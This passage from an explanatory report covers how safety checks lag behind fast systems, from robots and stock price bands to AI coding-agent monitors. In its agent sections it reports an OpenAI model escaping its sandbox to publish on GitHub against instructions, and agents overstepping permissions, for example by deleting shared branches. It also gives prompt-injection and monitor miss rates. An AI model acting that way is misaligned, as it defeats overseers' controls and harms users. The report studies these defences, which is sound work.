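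None of these methods can predict that a hospital will change its rules, but the hospital can announce a stricter rule before it takes effect. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so it should get at least that much notice of any limit that could require it to stop. A monitor can give this notice for a planned road closure, but not for oil spilled on the road.

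### Rules for making the switch

The enforcer should check a new constraint against the state it expects the robot to be in when the constraint takes effect, because the robot keeps moving until then. Suppose a delivery robot is 1.5 metres from a corridor that will close in half a second. It needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it passes a check based on its present position. But by the time the corridor closes, the robot will be only 0.75 metres away and unable to stop in time. If the enforcer predicts this and brakes immediately, the robot stops about 37 centimetres short of the corridor.

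*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a Simplex system that checks the predicted next state before each action of the fast policy and before each change between backup controllers. On a real robot, each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Checking a whole new route takes longer, so Iqbal's robot schedules the switch for a fixed interval after the model answers, which delays even a good route.

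The right response to a failed check depends on the update. The robot can reject a new route and keep the old one. But rejecting a newly detected danger would leave it using a permission that the monitor has found to be wrong, so the enforcer should instead start the fallback or move the robot out by the safest available path.

The enforcer should also replace all parts of a constraint together. Suppose the robot is allowed to drive at 1.5 metres per second in an empty corridor, and the monitor sends it into a ward where the limit is 0.5. If the new region takes effect before the new speed, the robot could drive through the ward at 1.5 metres per second, which neither version of the constraint allows. A partial update of this kind made a price cap go wrong at Aave, a cryptocurrency lending platform.

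Learned filters can have the same weakness. The filter for stationary obstacles in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* computes its margin by subtracting a learned correction from the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it computes both from the same observation. If software updated the correction but not the distance, the margin would combine values from two different scenes.

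To avoid this, the software can assemble the complete new constraint in spare memory and switch to it between two control steps. The switch adds a delay of at most one step, or 0.02 seconds on the delivery robot, but the whole update has to wait for its slowest part. If the speed limit is ready after 0.3 seconds and the region after 2, the speed limit takes effect 1.7 seconds later than it could have. A monitor can avoid that wait by first sending a complete constraint that combines the old region with the lower speed limit.

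Version numbers prevent an old answer from replacing a newer one. This matters most when a monitor runs several calls in parallel. Suppose one call starts at 0 seconds and takes 5, while another starts at 0.5 seconds and takes 2. The second call returns "closed" for a corridor, and the enforcer applies that answer at 2.5 seconds. At 5 seconds the first call returns "open", based on an older image. An enforcer that used whichever answer arrived last would reopen the corridor. The version numbers should therefore follow the order in which the images were taken, and the enforcer should accept an answer only if its number is higher than that of the one in force.

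Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but rejecting an answer wastes the call that produced it. If the monitor sends only changes, such as "also allow the east ward", a lost message adds delay, because an enforcer that holds version 12 and receives a change that applies to version 13 has to request the full constraint and wait for the reply. Discarding a late prohibition is riskier than discarding a late permission, because the slower call may have detected a hazard that the quicker one missed. The enforcer could keep such a prohibition until a newer observation specifically rules out the hazard.

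Finally, the enforcer should limit rapid switching between permitting and forbidding. Near the edge of a safe set, small fluctuations can turn a safety filter on and off many times a second, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the system returns control to the fast policy only when the robot is well inside the region where recovery is certain. Making the threshold for switching back stricter than the one for switching away is called *hysteresis*. While a backup is in control, the system may switch only to another backup with a shorter maximum recovery time, so it can't alternate between two backups.

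For the delivery robot, the enforcer could close a corridor after one judgement of "closed" and reopen it only after three judgements of "open" in a row. Closing would be as fast as before, but reopening would take 4 seconds longer if the monitor updated every 2 seconds. Each false alarm would also keep the corridor closed for longer. If the monitor wrongly judged an open corridor closed 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, the robot could use the corridor 86% of the time instead of 95%.

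## How have limits in automated trading gone out of date?

A share price has no maximum rate of change, so no margin can guarantee that a price limit will still be appropriate when the next order arrives. Markets therefore use several limits, which computers and people revise at different speeds, and they can stop trading when a price reaches an outdated limit.

### Order checks, price bands and risk reviews

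In the United States, the broker makes the first check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, requires brokers to have controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a preset limit on price, size or capital, or seems to duplicate an earlier order. The exchange then prevents trades outside a *price band*, a range around the stock's recent average price. Both checks are blocking enforcers.

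The slow monitors are usually people, such as the risk manager who watches a firm's total positions during the day. The committee that runs the US price bands reviews their width once a year, and the *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to change it.

### How the US price band moves

The US bands, known as limit-up/limit-down, came into operation in 2013. The exchanges designed them in response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the prices of individual shares swung sharply within a short time. The full rules are in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The lower and upper bands are

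$$B = R\,(1 \pm p),$$

where $R$ is the reference price and $p$ is a fixed percentage. For shares above \$3, $p$ is 5% if the company is in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. The LULD Plan website gives the example of a large company's share at \$25, whose bands are \$23.75 and \$26.25.

The reference price is the average price of all eligible trades in the previous five minutes. A central computer recalculates this average continuously but changes the bands only when the average has moved by at least 1%. It keeps each reference price for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays in force.

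These delays protect the band from mistaken trades. If 99 trades in the last five minutes were at \$100 and one was at \$50 by mistake, the average is \$99.50 and the band stays where it is. A band that followed the latest trade would drop to around \$50 and allow more trades at the wrong price. However, the delays also make the band lag behind real changes.

Suppose a large company's share has been trading at \$100, so its lower band is \$95. Bad news arrives and the price falls steadily by \$2 a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. For the first five minutes, the price after $t$ minutes is $100 - 2t$, but the five-minute average is $100 - 0.2t^2$ because it still includes trades from before the news.

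| Time after the news | Price | Five-minute average | Reference price | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | \$100.00 | \$100.00 | \$100.00 | \$95.00 |
| 2 min | \$96.00 | \$99.20 | \$100.00 | \$95.00 |
| 2 min 14 s | \$95.53 | \$99.00 | \$99.00 | \$94.05 |
| 2 min 58 s | \$94.05 | \$98.23 | \$99.00 | \$94.05 |

The band moves down once, when the average has fallen by 1%, and the price reaches it 44 seconds later. The average has not yet fallen by another 1%, so the band can't move again. If the price fell by only \$1 a minute, the band would stay below it for more than half an hour.

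When the lowest offer to sell reaches the lower band, the share enters a *limit state*, and the computer stops updating the band. If buyers accept all the offers at \$94.05 or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues with a new band. Otherwise the band can't keep up with the price, so the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then tries to reopen it, normally with an auction. The reopening price becomes the next reference price.

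The pause does not protect people who sell before it begins. In the earlier example of a jump from \$100 to \$120, they get at most \$105.

### Fixed bands at night

US exchanges were due to start overnight trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) permits simpler price bands that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. For most shares, the lower band is 20% below the lower of the official closing price and the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two.

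The exchanges based the band on two prices because a closing price alone "may become stale" when companies publish news in the evening. Suppose a share closes at \$100 and falls to \$80 by 7:45 p.m. after poor results. A band around the closing price would run from \$80 to \$120, so the share could not fall further that night. The approved band runs from \$64 to \$120.

By 4 a.m. even the later price is more than eight hours old. Trading doesn't pause automatically, because the exchanges expect too few traders at night for a reopening auction to work well. Instead, they reject orders outside the band, and a share's main exchange can halt trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges estimated from an existing overnight market's data that the bands would affect an average of about one share or fund a night. They expect to introduce moving bands in late 2027, according to the SEC notice.

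### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at the broker Knight Capital, where people had to stop a fast order router by hand. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was ordinary software rather than a learned policy, but it was also a fast system with slower monitors, in this case people.

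In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. The new code reused a flag that had once activated this function. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started the old function on the eighth server.

The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information, so it kept trading as if the customers still needed shares, which was no longer true.

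The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about \$3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about \$3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than \$460 million, or about \$10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight's staff had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the disused function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of \$2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed \$2 million within the first second.

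But nothing connected that limit to the router. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades, and it did not show the limits or raise an alarm. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so the staff were relying on outdated and inaccurate information. To fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but this started the old function on those servers too.

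The router had a price check. When a customer's order arrived, the check limited its price to within 9.5% of the best market price at that moment, which could go out of date while the order waited. The check did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 orders, and it would have allowed duplicate orders at ordinary prices. Knight needed a check on the total orders sent, but the SEC notes that it had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

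Knight had already lost nearly \$7.5 million to stale data in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading began on Monday. Knight corrected that system but did not add a general test for stale data. It later paid \$12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### A wrong band in June 2024

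On 3 June 2024, faulty price bands halted trading in up to 40 US stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares appeared on screens at \$185, down 99.97% from a previous close of more than \$620,000 (Pringle, 2024, *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway shares*).

These bands were wrong, but nobody has established that they were out of date. The Consolidated Tape Association, which publishes them, said the fault lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and might have come from a new software release (The Stack, 2024). The association ended the fault by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the previous version.

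Correct bands would have prevented ordinary trades at \$185, since even a 10% band would have set a lower limit of about \$558,000. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled all trades in the shares at or below \$603,718.30. An exchange can sometimes reverse the effects of a wrong limit by cancelling trades, but a robot can't undo a collision.

### How a brake kept Aave's price cap out of date

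Aave is a lending platform on the Ethereum blockchain where users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral to borrow another. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may repay part of the loan in exchange for collateral worth slightly more, which is called a *liquidation*. On 10 March 2026 a price cap that was meant to protect Aave caused liquidations by mistake.

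The collateral was wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against another token, stETH. An attacker who could inflate the exchange rate between them could borrow against value that did not exist, so Aave caps the rate. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by one of Aave's risk advisers, gives the formula:

$$\text{cap} = r_0 + g\,(t - t_0),$$

where $r_0$ is a stored exchange rate, $t_0$ is its time stamp, $t$ is the present time and $g$ is the fastest growth allowed. The stored rate and its time stamp are a snapshot, and the growth term is a rule that keeps the cap current as the snapshot ages.

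Aave also let the stored rate rise by at most 3% every three days, which limited how far a single bad update could raise the cap.

Before the incident, nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. It was 1.1572, while the true rate was about 1.229. The cap still worked because the stored rate's time stamp was just as old, so the formula had added more than a year's growth.

That morning, Aave's governance process gave an automated risk agent from the company Chaos Labs permission to update the snapshot. The agent made its first update about two hours later. The calculation below uses the figures in Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*. The agent tried to store the rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282, together with the time stamp from that day. This required an increase of

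$$\frac{1.2282}{1.1572} - 1 = 6.1\%.$$

The brake allowed only 3%, so the stored rate became

$$1.1572 \times 1.03 = 1.1919.$$

The brake did not apply to the time stamp, which moved all the way to seven days before the update. The formula therefore added only seven days' growth, about 0.0020, to a rate that was still much too low:

$$\text{cap} = 1.1919 + 0.0020 = 1.1939.$$

This was about 2.85% below the true rate, and Aave undervalued the collateral by the same percentage. The error came from mixing two snapshots, either of which would have worked if used in full.

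| Stored rate | Time stamp | Cap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1572 | Over a year old | Above the true rate | None |
| 1.2282 | 7 days old | 1.230 | None |
| 1.1919 | 7 days old | 1.1939 | Collateral undervalued by 2.85% |

The error affected borrowers whose collateral was less than about 3% above the required minimum. Within two minutes, 34 accounts had 47 liquidations worth about \$26 million in total. LlamaRisk estimates that the borrowers lost about \$1.03 million, mostly because liquidators received too much collateral at the wrong price.

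Chaos Labs confirmed a pause on further updates after an hour and a half, and the price was correct again after 4 hours and 8 minutes. By then the liquidations had long finished, so only a check before the update could have prevented them. The update went from submission to execution in one blockchain block, without human review, according to the trade blog Rekt's *Aave*. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH, Ethereum's currency, for the borrowers and planned to pay up to 345 ETH more from its treasury, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering \$26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

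### What to do when the brake binds

A brake on updates can itself keep a limit out of date. If a value has drifted by a factor $F$ and each update can change it by a factor of at most $1 + s$, then catching up takes

$$n = \frac{\ln F}{\ln(1+s)}$$

updates, rounded up. For Aave, $F = 1.061$ and $s = 0.03$, so $n$ is just over 2 and the agent needed three updates. The stored rate could have reached 1.2277 after three days and 1.2282 only after six.

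The 3% limit would hardly have mattered in normal use. Answering questions about its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs said that wstETH's exchange rate normally changes by only 0.06 to 0.08% a week. Chaos Labs had chosen the same limit for all tokens with such a cap, some of which grow faster. The limit caused trouble because the stored rate had gone so long without an update.

As one remedy, Chaos Labs plans to match the time stamp to the rate that the brake allows. The cap may grow by about 0.0020 a week, so a stored rate of 1.1919 would have needed a time stamp about 19 weeks old to give the intended cap of 1.230. This follows the earlier rule that an enforcer should replace all parts of a constraint together.

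Another remedy is to calculate the new cap before installing it. In its response to the *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk argues that the failure was entirely predictable and that comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would have revealed it. *Chaos Risk Agents*, the proposal for these agents, describes checks on the delay and size of updates, but numbers that pass such checks individually can still form a bad combination.

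Chaos Labs planned to add a check of the resulting cap, but it was wary of automatically pausing liquidations whenever the cap seemed too low, because an attack may inflate the exchange rate, and the cap has to be below that rate to work. This objection is much weaker against a check before an update. If an attacker inflated the rate and the check therefore rejected a good update, the old cap would remain in force and could still block the inflated rate. Chaos Labs has since stopped working for Aave, and LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* reports a review of how Aave handles the waiting times between updates.

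### Language models that guide faster traders

Some researchers now let a language model set the strategy for a faster trading program. Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, had language models write high-level strategies for a trading agent that learns by trial and error, and experts reviewed the economic reasoning behind them. The guided agents had a higher Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) than unguided ones, and their largest fall from a peak was smaller. Neither measure shows how long the model took. *Agentic Trading* describes a similar system, FinRL-DeepSeek, which also improved risk-adjusted returns in simulation.

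*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tests PACE on a narrower task. A fund that wants to buy many shares usually splits the order into smaller ones. PACE uses a language model to plan over the longer period and handles short-term trading in a separate stage. On data from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, it beat the best of several standard methods, which included fixed schedules and learned models, by 0.65 basis points, or \$6.50 for every \$100,000 traded. This result measures trading cost rather than delay. A test on market data reflects the effect of slow reasoning only if it penalises late answers, as HFTBench does.

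Wang and Saxena measured delay by running TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 schemes in their review, five times in its fastest configuration. The median decision took over four minutes. The official price band can change eight times in four minutes, and a share that typically moves 10 cents in a second moves about \$1.55, by the earlier square-root rule for random price movements. Such a system could set a strategy for the week, but its price limits would need a wide margin or a rule that adjusted them as the market moved.

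Limits on borrowing can also go out of date. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) analyses six months of trading by two fleets of language-model agents. A slider setting fixed the agents' *leverage*, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, while the market's volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. At a leverage of 10, a 10% price move in the wrong direction wipes out the whole stake. A move that large is ten times the daily average if the price typically moves 1% a day, but less than twice the daily average if it typically moves 5.7%. One slider setting accounted for 62% of the forced closures.

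The study recommends replacing the trading tool's fixed leverage limit with a rule that adjusts leverage to recent volatility. In the example, leverage would fall from 10 to about 1.75 when volatility rose 5.7-fold. The study found no measurable difference in decision quality between leading models over its time horizon. A *bracket*, a pair of standing orders that close a position at a set gain or loss, did better than every exit policy that relied on an agent's discretion. The bracket can close the position as soon as the price reaches either level, without waiting for the model.

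## Should a tool-using agent wait for its monitor?

A trading program that waits for a reasoning model may miss the price it wanted, but a tool-using agent often has time for a check. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands, might need 5 seconds per step, so a 3-second blocking check before every step would make each one take 60% longer. Whether the agent should wait depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action.

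### Actions that can and can't be undone

If the agent spoils a file under version control and an asynchronous check finds the mistake ten minutes later, the user can restore an earlier version in a minute. But nobody can unsend an email, and strangers may copy a published password before anyone takes it down.

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful and $q$ the share of harmful actions that the check catches. Let $R$ be the harm that remains if somebody discovers the action later, including the work of undoing it. If waiting costs $w$ per action, a blocking check is worth its delay when

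$$p\,q\,R > w.$$

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a 3-second check catches 83% of the harmful ones, waiting is worthwhile when $R$ is more than about 3,600 seconds, or an hour of work. Restoring a file takes much less work than that, while recovering from the deletion of a customer database may take far more. False alarms add to $w$, so a check that often blocks harmless actions is worthwhile only when $R$ is larger.

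A *tiered check* applies a cheap test to every action and a slower one only to some of them.

| Type of check | What it can prevent | Delay for the agent | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, on every action | The harmful action itself | The full time of the check, at every step | The request and the steps so far |
| Asynchronous | Further harm after the alarm | None, unless it pauses the agent | The whole session, including the results of each action |
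| Tiered and blocking | Harmful actions that the cheap test passes on | Short for most actions, long for a few | Little in the cheap test, more in the slow one |

A blocking check also works only on actions that pass through it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, and then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

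The sandbox was supposed to block that upload. Once the model got around it, nothing else prevented the upload to GitHub. An asynchronous monitor would have had up to an hour to detect the attempts and pause the session.

### Checks that run while the agent works

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity.

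Delays are much longer when people have to investigate the alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for models that use tools during training and evaluation. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system flagging a concern. If the concern probably involves a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

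Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent that takes a step every 5 seconds could take 720 steps before the pause. The full delay may be longer, because the targets measure time from when the system surfaces the concern rather than from when the agent acts. Such a delay is acceptable only if the agent can't do lasting damage before the pause. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its training environments at the same time. Although the agents don't wait for the monitor, it still needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

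OpenAI had already combined both kinds of check for its chat and image products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model that judges content against a written policy. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the content that needs review. Safety Reasoner blocks unsafe images and videos while the system is generating them. In some other cases it runs asynchronously so that users get a quick reply. A user may then see a harmful answer before the check finds it, but OpenAI can still intervene afterwards and prevent the next one. In some product launches, Safety Reasoner used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

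### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a model makes the decision instead, and the system is designed to use that model only where a mistake could do real damage.

Many actions skip the model's check. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the agent does both without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without waiting, because the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode suspends very broad rules. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, would let the agent do almost anything without a check.

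Shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes outside the project and work handed to another agent all have to wait for the model. The model first acts as a fast filter, producing a single token that means "block" or "allow". It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the same model examines the action again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse nearly all the computation from the filter.

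When the final verdict is to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the program.

Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real *overeager* actions and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent was asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program) and also tried to delete branches on the shared server.

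| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. This follows from the order of the checks. Auto mode blocks an action only if the filter and the reasoning both reject it. Reasoning can clear a harmless action that the filter flagged, but it never receives a dangerous action that the filter allowed. If the filter misses a share $m$ of dangerous actions and the reasoning wrongly clears a share $r$ of those it receives, the total share missed is

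$$M = m + (1-m)\,r.$$

With $m = 6.6\%$ and $M = 17\%$, $r$ is about 11%. Even if better reasoning brought $r$ down to zero, $M$ would still be 6.6%. Only a better or more cautious filter could reduce it further, and a more cautious filter would send more actions to the slow check. If the filter took 0.3 seconds and the slow check took 5 seconds, the average delay would be about 0.7 seconds with 8.5% of actions flagged and 1.8 seconds with 30% flagged.

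The extra misses look more reasonable when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. With reasoning added, auto mode would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A user who faced 850 false alarms might well turn the check off.

The 17% is uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

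### A sandbox as the first tier

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox where it may edit files in a chosen folder and run commands without internet access. A separate reviewing agent has to approve any action outside these limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that, of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

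In tests with invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of the most serious actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. That second rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included deleting and altering data, partly because the reviewer rated some of those cases too minor to deny.

The sandbox has the same weakness as a fast filter, because the reviewer never receives the actions that stay inside it. An agent could ruin the files in its own folder without review. The user can reverse that damage if there is a recent copy, so the arrangement works best when the sandbox contains only things the user can restore.

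Reviewers also give inconsistent verdicts. When Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, ran the same cases repeatedly through its reviewing model, some verdicts changed. Cursor took this to mean that the instructions were unclear, and tightened them. Inconsistency is a particular problem if the agent can try again. If a reviewer blocks a dangerous action 90% of the time and each verdict is independent, the agent has a 27% chance of getting it through in three attempts. The limits on repeated denials reduce this risk. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex, the agent has to stop after three denials in a row or 10 within its last 50 reviews. Codex also tells the agent that a timeout, unlike a denial, is not evidence that the action is unsafe.

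### How much should the monitor read?

Some of the context that can help a monitor comes from the agent it monitors. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. This keeps the agent's arguments that a deletion is safe, and instructions hidden in web pages, from reaching the monitor. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool outputs made the monitor worse at detecting overeager actions. It missed the fewest when given only the agent's actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

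The drawback is that if the agent cancels a computing job called "abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. Its reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and the tool outputs, but not the agent's private reasoning, and can look up missing facts.

After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic's main remedy was to give its model a few more facts about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a second test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from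 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the check, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Even a complete transcript may not show what a command will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it might remove leftovers from the last build, and in another it might remove the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore run the command before judging it. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

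1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox.
2. It runs the command there, keeps the output from the agent, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the agent gets the output and continues from the new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

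The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an apparently harmless tool deleted or overwrote something important. Harm occurred in 7.8% of them with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Monitors that read only text tended to block both or neither, since the text was the same. Caper's advantage was smaller on 682 other tasks, where the danger was often easier to see. Harm occurred in 6.7% of those with Caper and in 14.8% with the next best system. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't show how well Anthropic's own version would have done.

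Caper keeps a command reversible until the model has checked its effects. The agent still has to wait for the command and the verdict, and if the model rejects a ten-minute build, those ten minutes are lost. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall data that has left the machine, so Wu and colleagues turn off the network and record only the attempted connection. Actions like sending an email or paying a bill must be checked beforehand.

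### Reasoning without writing it out

Tiered checks exist because reasoning about every action takes too long. A monitor that reasoned fast enough could check every action without relying on a quick filter that might miss things. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, try to reach that speed with *latent policy guardrails*, small models that reason without writing words.

A reasoning model normally writes a token, reads it back and uses it to compute the next one. LPG instead converts its internal state $h_t$, a list of numbers, directly into its next input:

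$$e_{t+1} = \text{Proj}(h_t),$$

where Proj is a small learned network. It takes four such steps to work out what the user intends and six to work out which rules apply, and then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". To train it, the researchers had a larger model write out its reasoning for about 40,000 examples. LPG learned to reach the same internal state just before the verdict as it would have reached after reading that reasoning. Without this part of the training, its accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

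The table gives averages over two sets of tests in which a model has to judge text against a list of rules.

| Model | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, immediate answer | 0.24 s | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 8.38 s | 71.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply written rules | 1.30 s | 76.7% |
| LPG, ten latent steps | 0.75 s | 84.5% |

LPG was 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out its reasoning, and more accurate, but much of its lead in accuracy comes from a test set that closely resembles its training examples. The effect of the latent steps is clearer when versions of LPG are compared on the harder test set, where accuracy was 68.1% with no latent steps, 72.2% with ten, and 73.1% with written reasoning. The ten latent steps gave about four fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, which took almost five times as long.

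Li and colleagues also tested whether existing monitors adapt when the rules change. They took texts that broke a rule and removed that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 82% of cases when it reasoned in writing, while DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. A monitor that doesn't change its verdict would keep enforcing a rule after the user had withdrawn it, so its constraint would be out of date however quickly it answered. To discourage this, LPG's training used a different list of rules for nearly every example.

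Most of these tests use conversations rather than an agent's actions. On records of agents using websites, LPG did barely better than a smaller version of DynaGuard and clearly worse than GPT-4o, a much larger model. The researchers suggest using LPG to check tool calls before they run, but have not yet tested this. People can't read LPG's latent steps, although its verdict names the rule that the text broke.

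### Would a person do better?

In August 2026 Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not that it was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

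The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Having them review those commands would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. By the earlier formula, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a person takes 10 seconds to review each action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the wait is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds about 20 hours of work.

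Anthropic designed and paid for this study of its own product, and published it when making auto mode the default on several plans. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have favoured auto mode. In its earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions, which were harder to recognise. The comparison counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused every request would have scored 100%. Some of the decline in long sessions may come from differences between testers, if those who approved requests quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

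Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The harm grades also came from a model.

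By November 2026, Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review these changes better than the testers did if they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger, but the higher rate still suggests people read plans more carefully than they read individual commands late in a long series.

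## How do agents come to act on checks that no longer hold?

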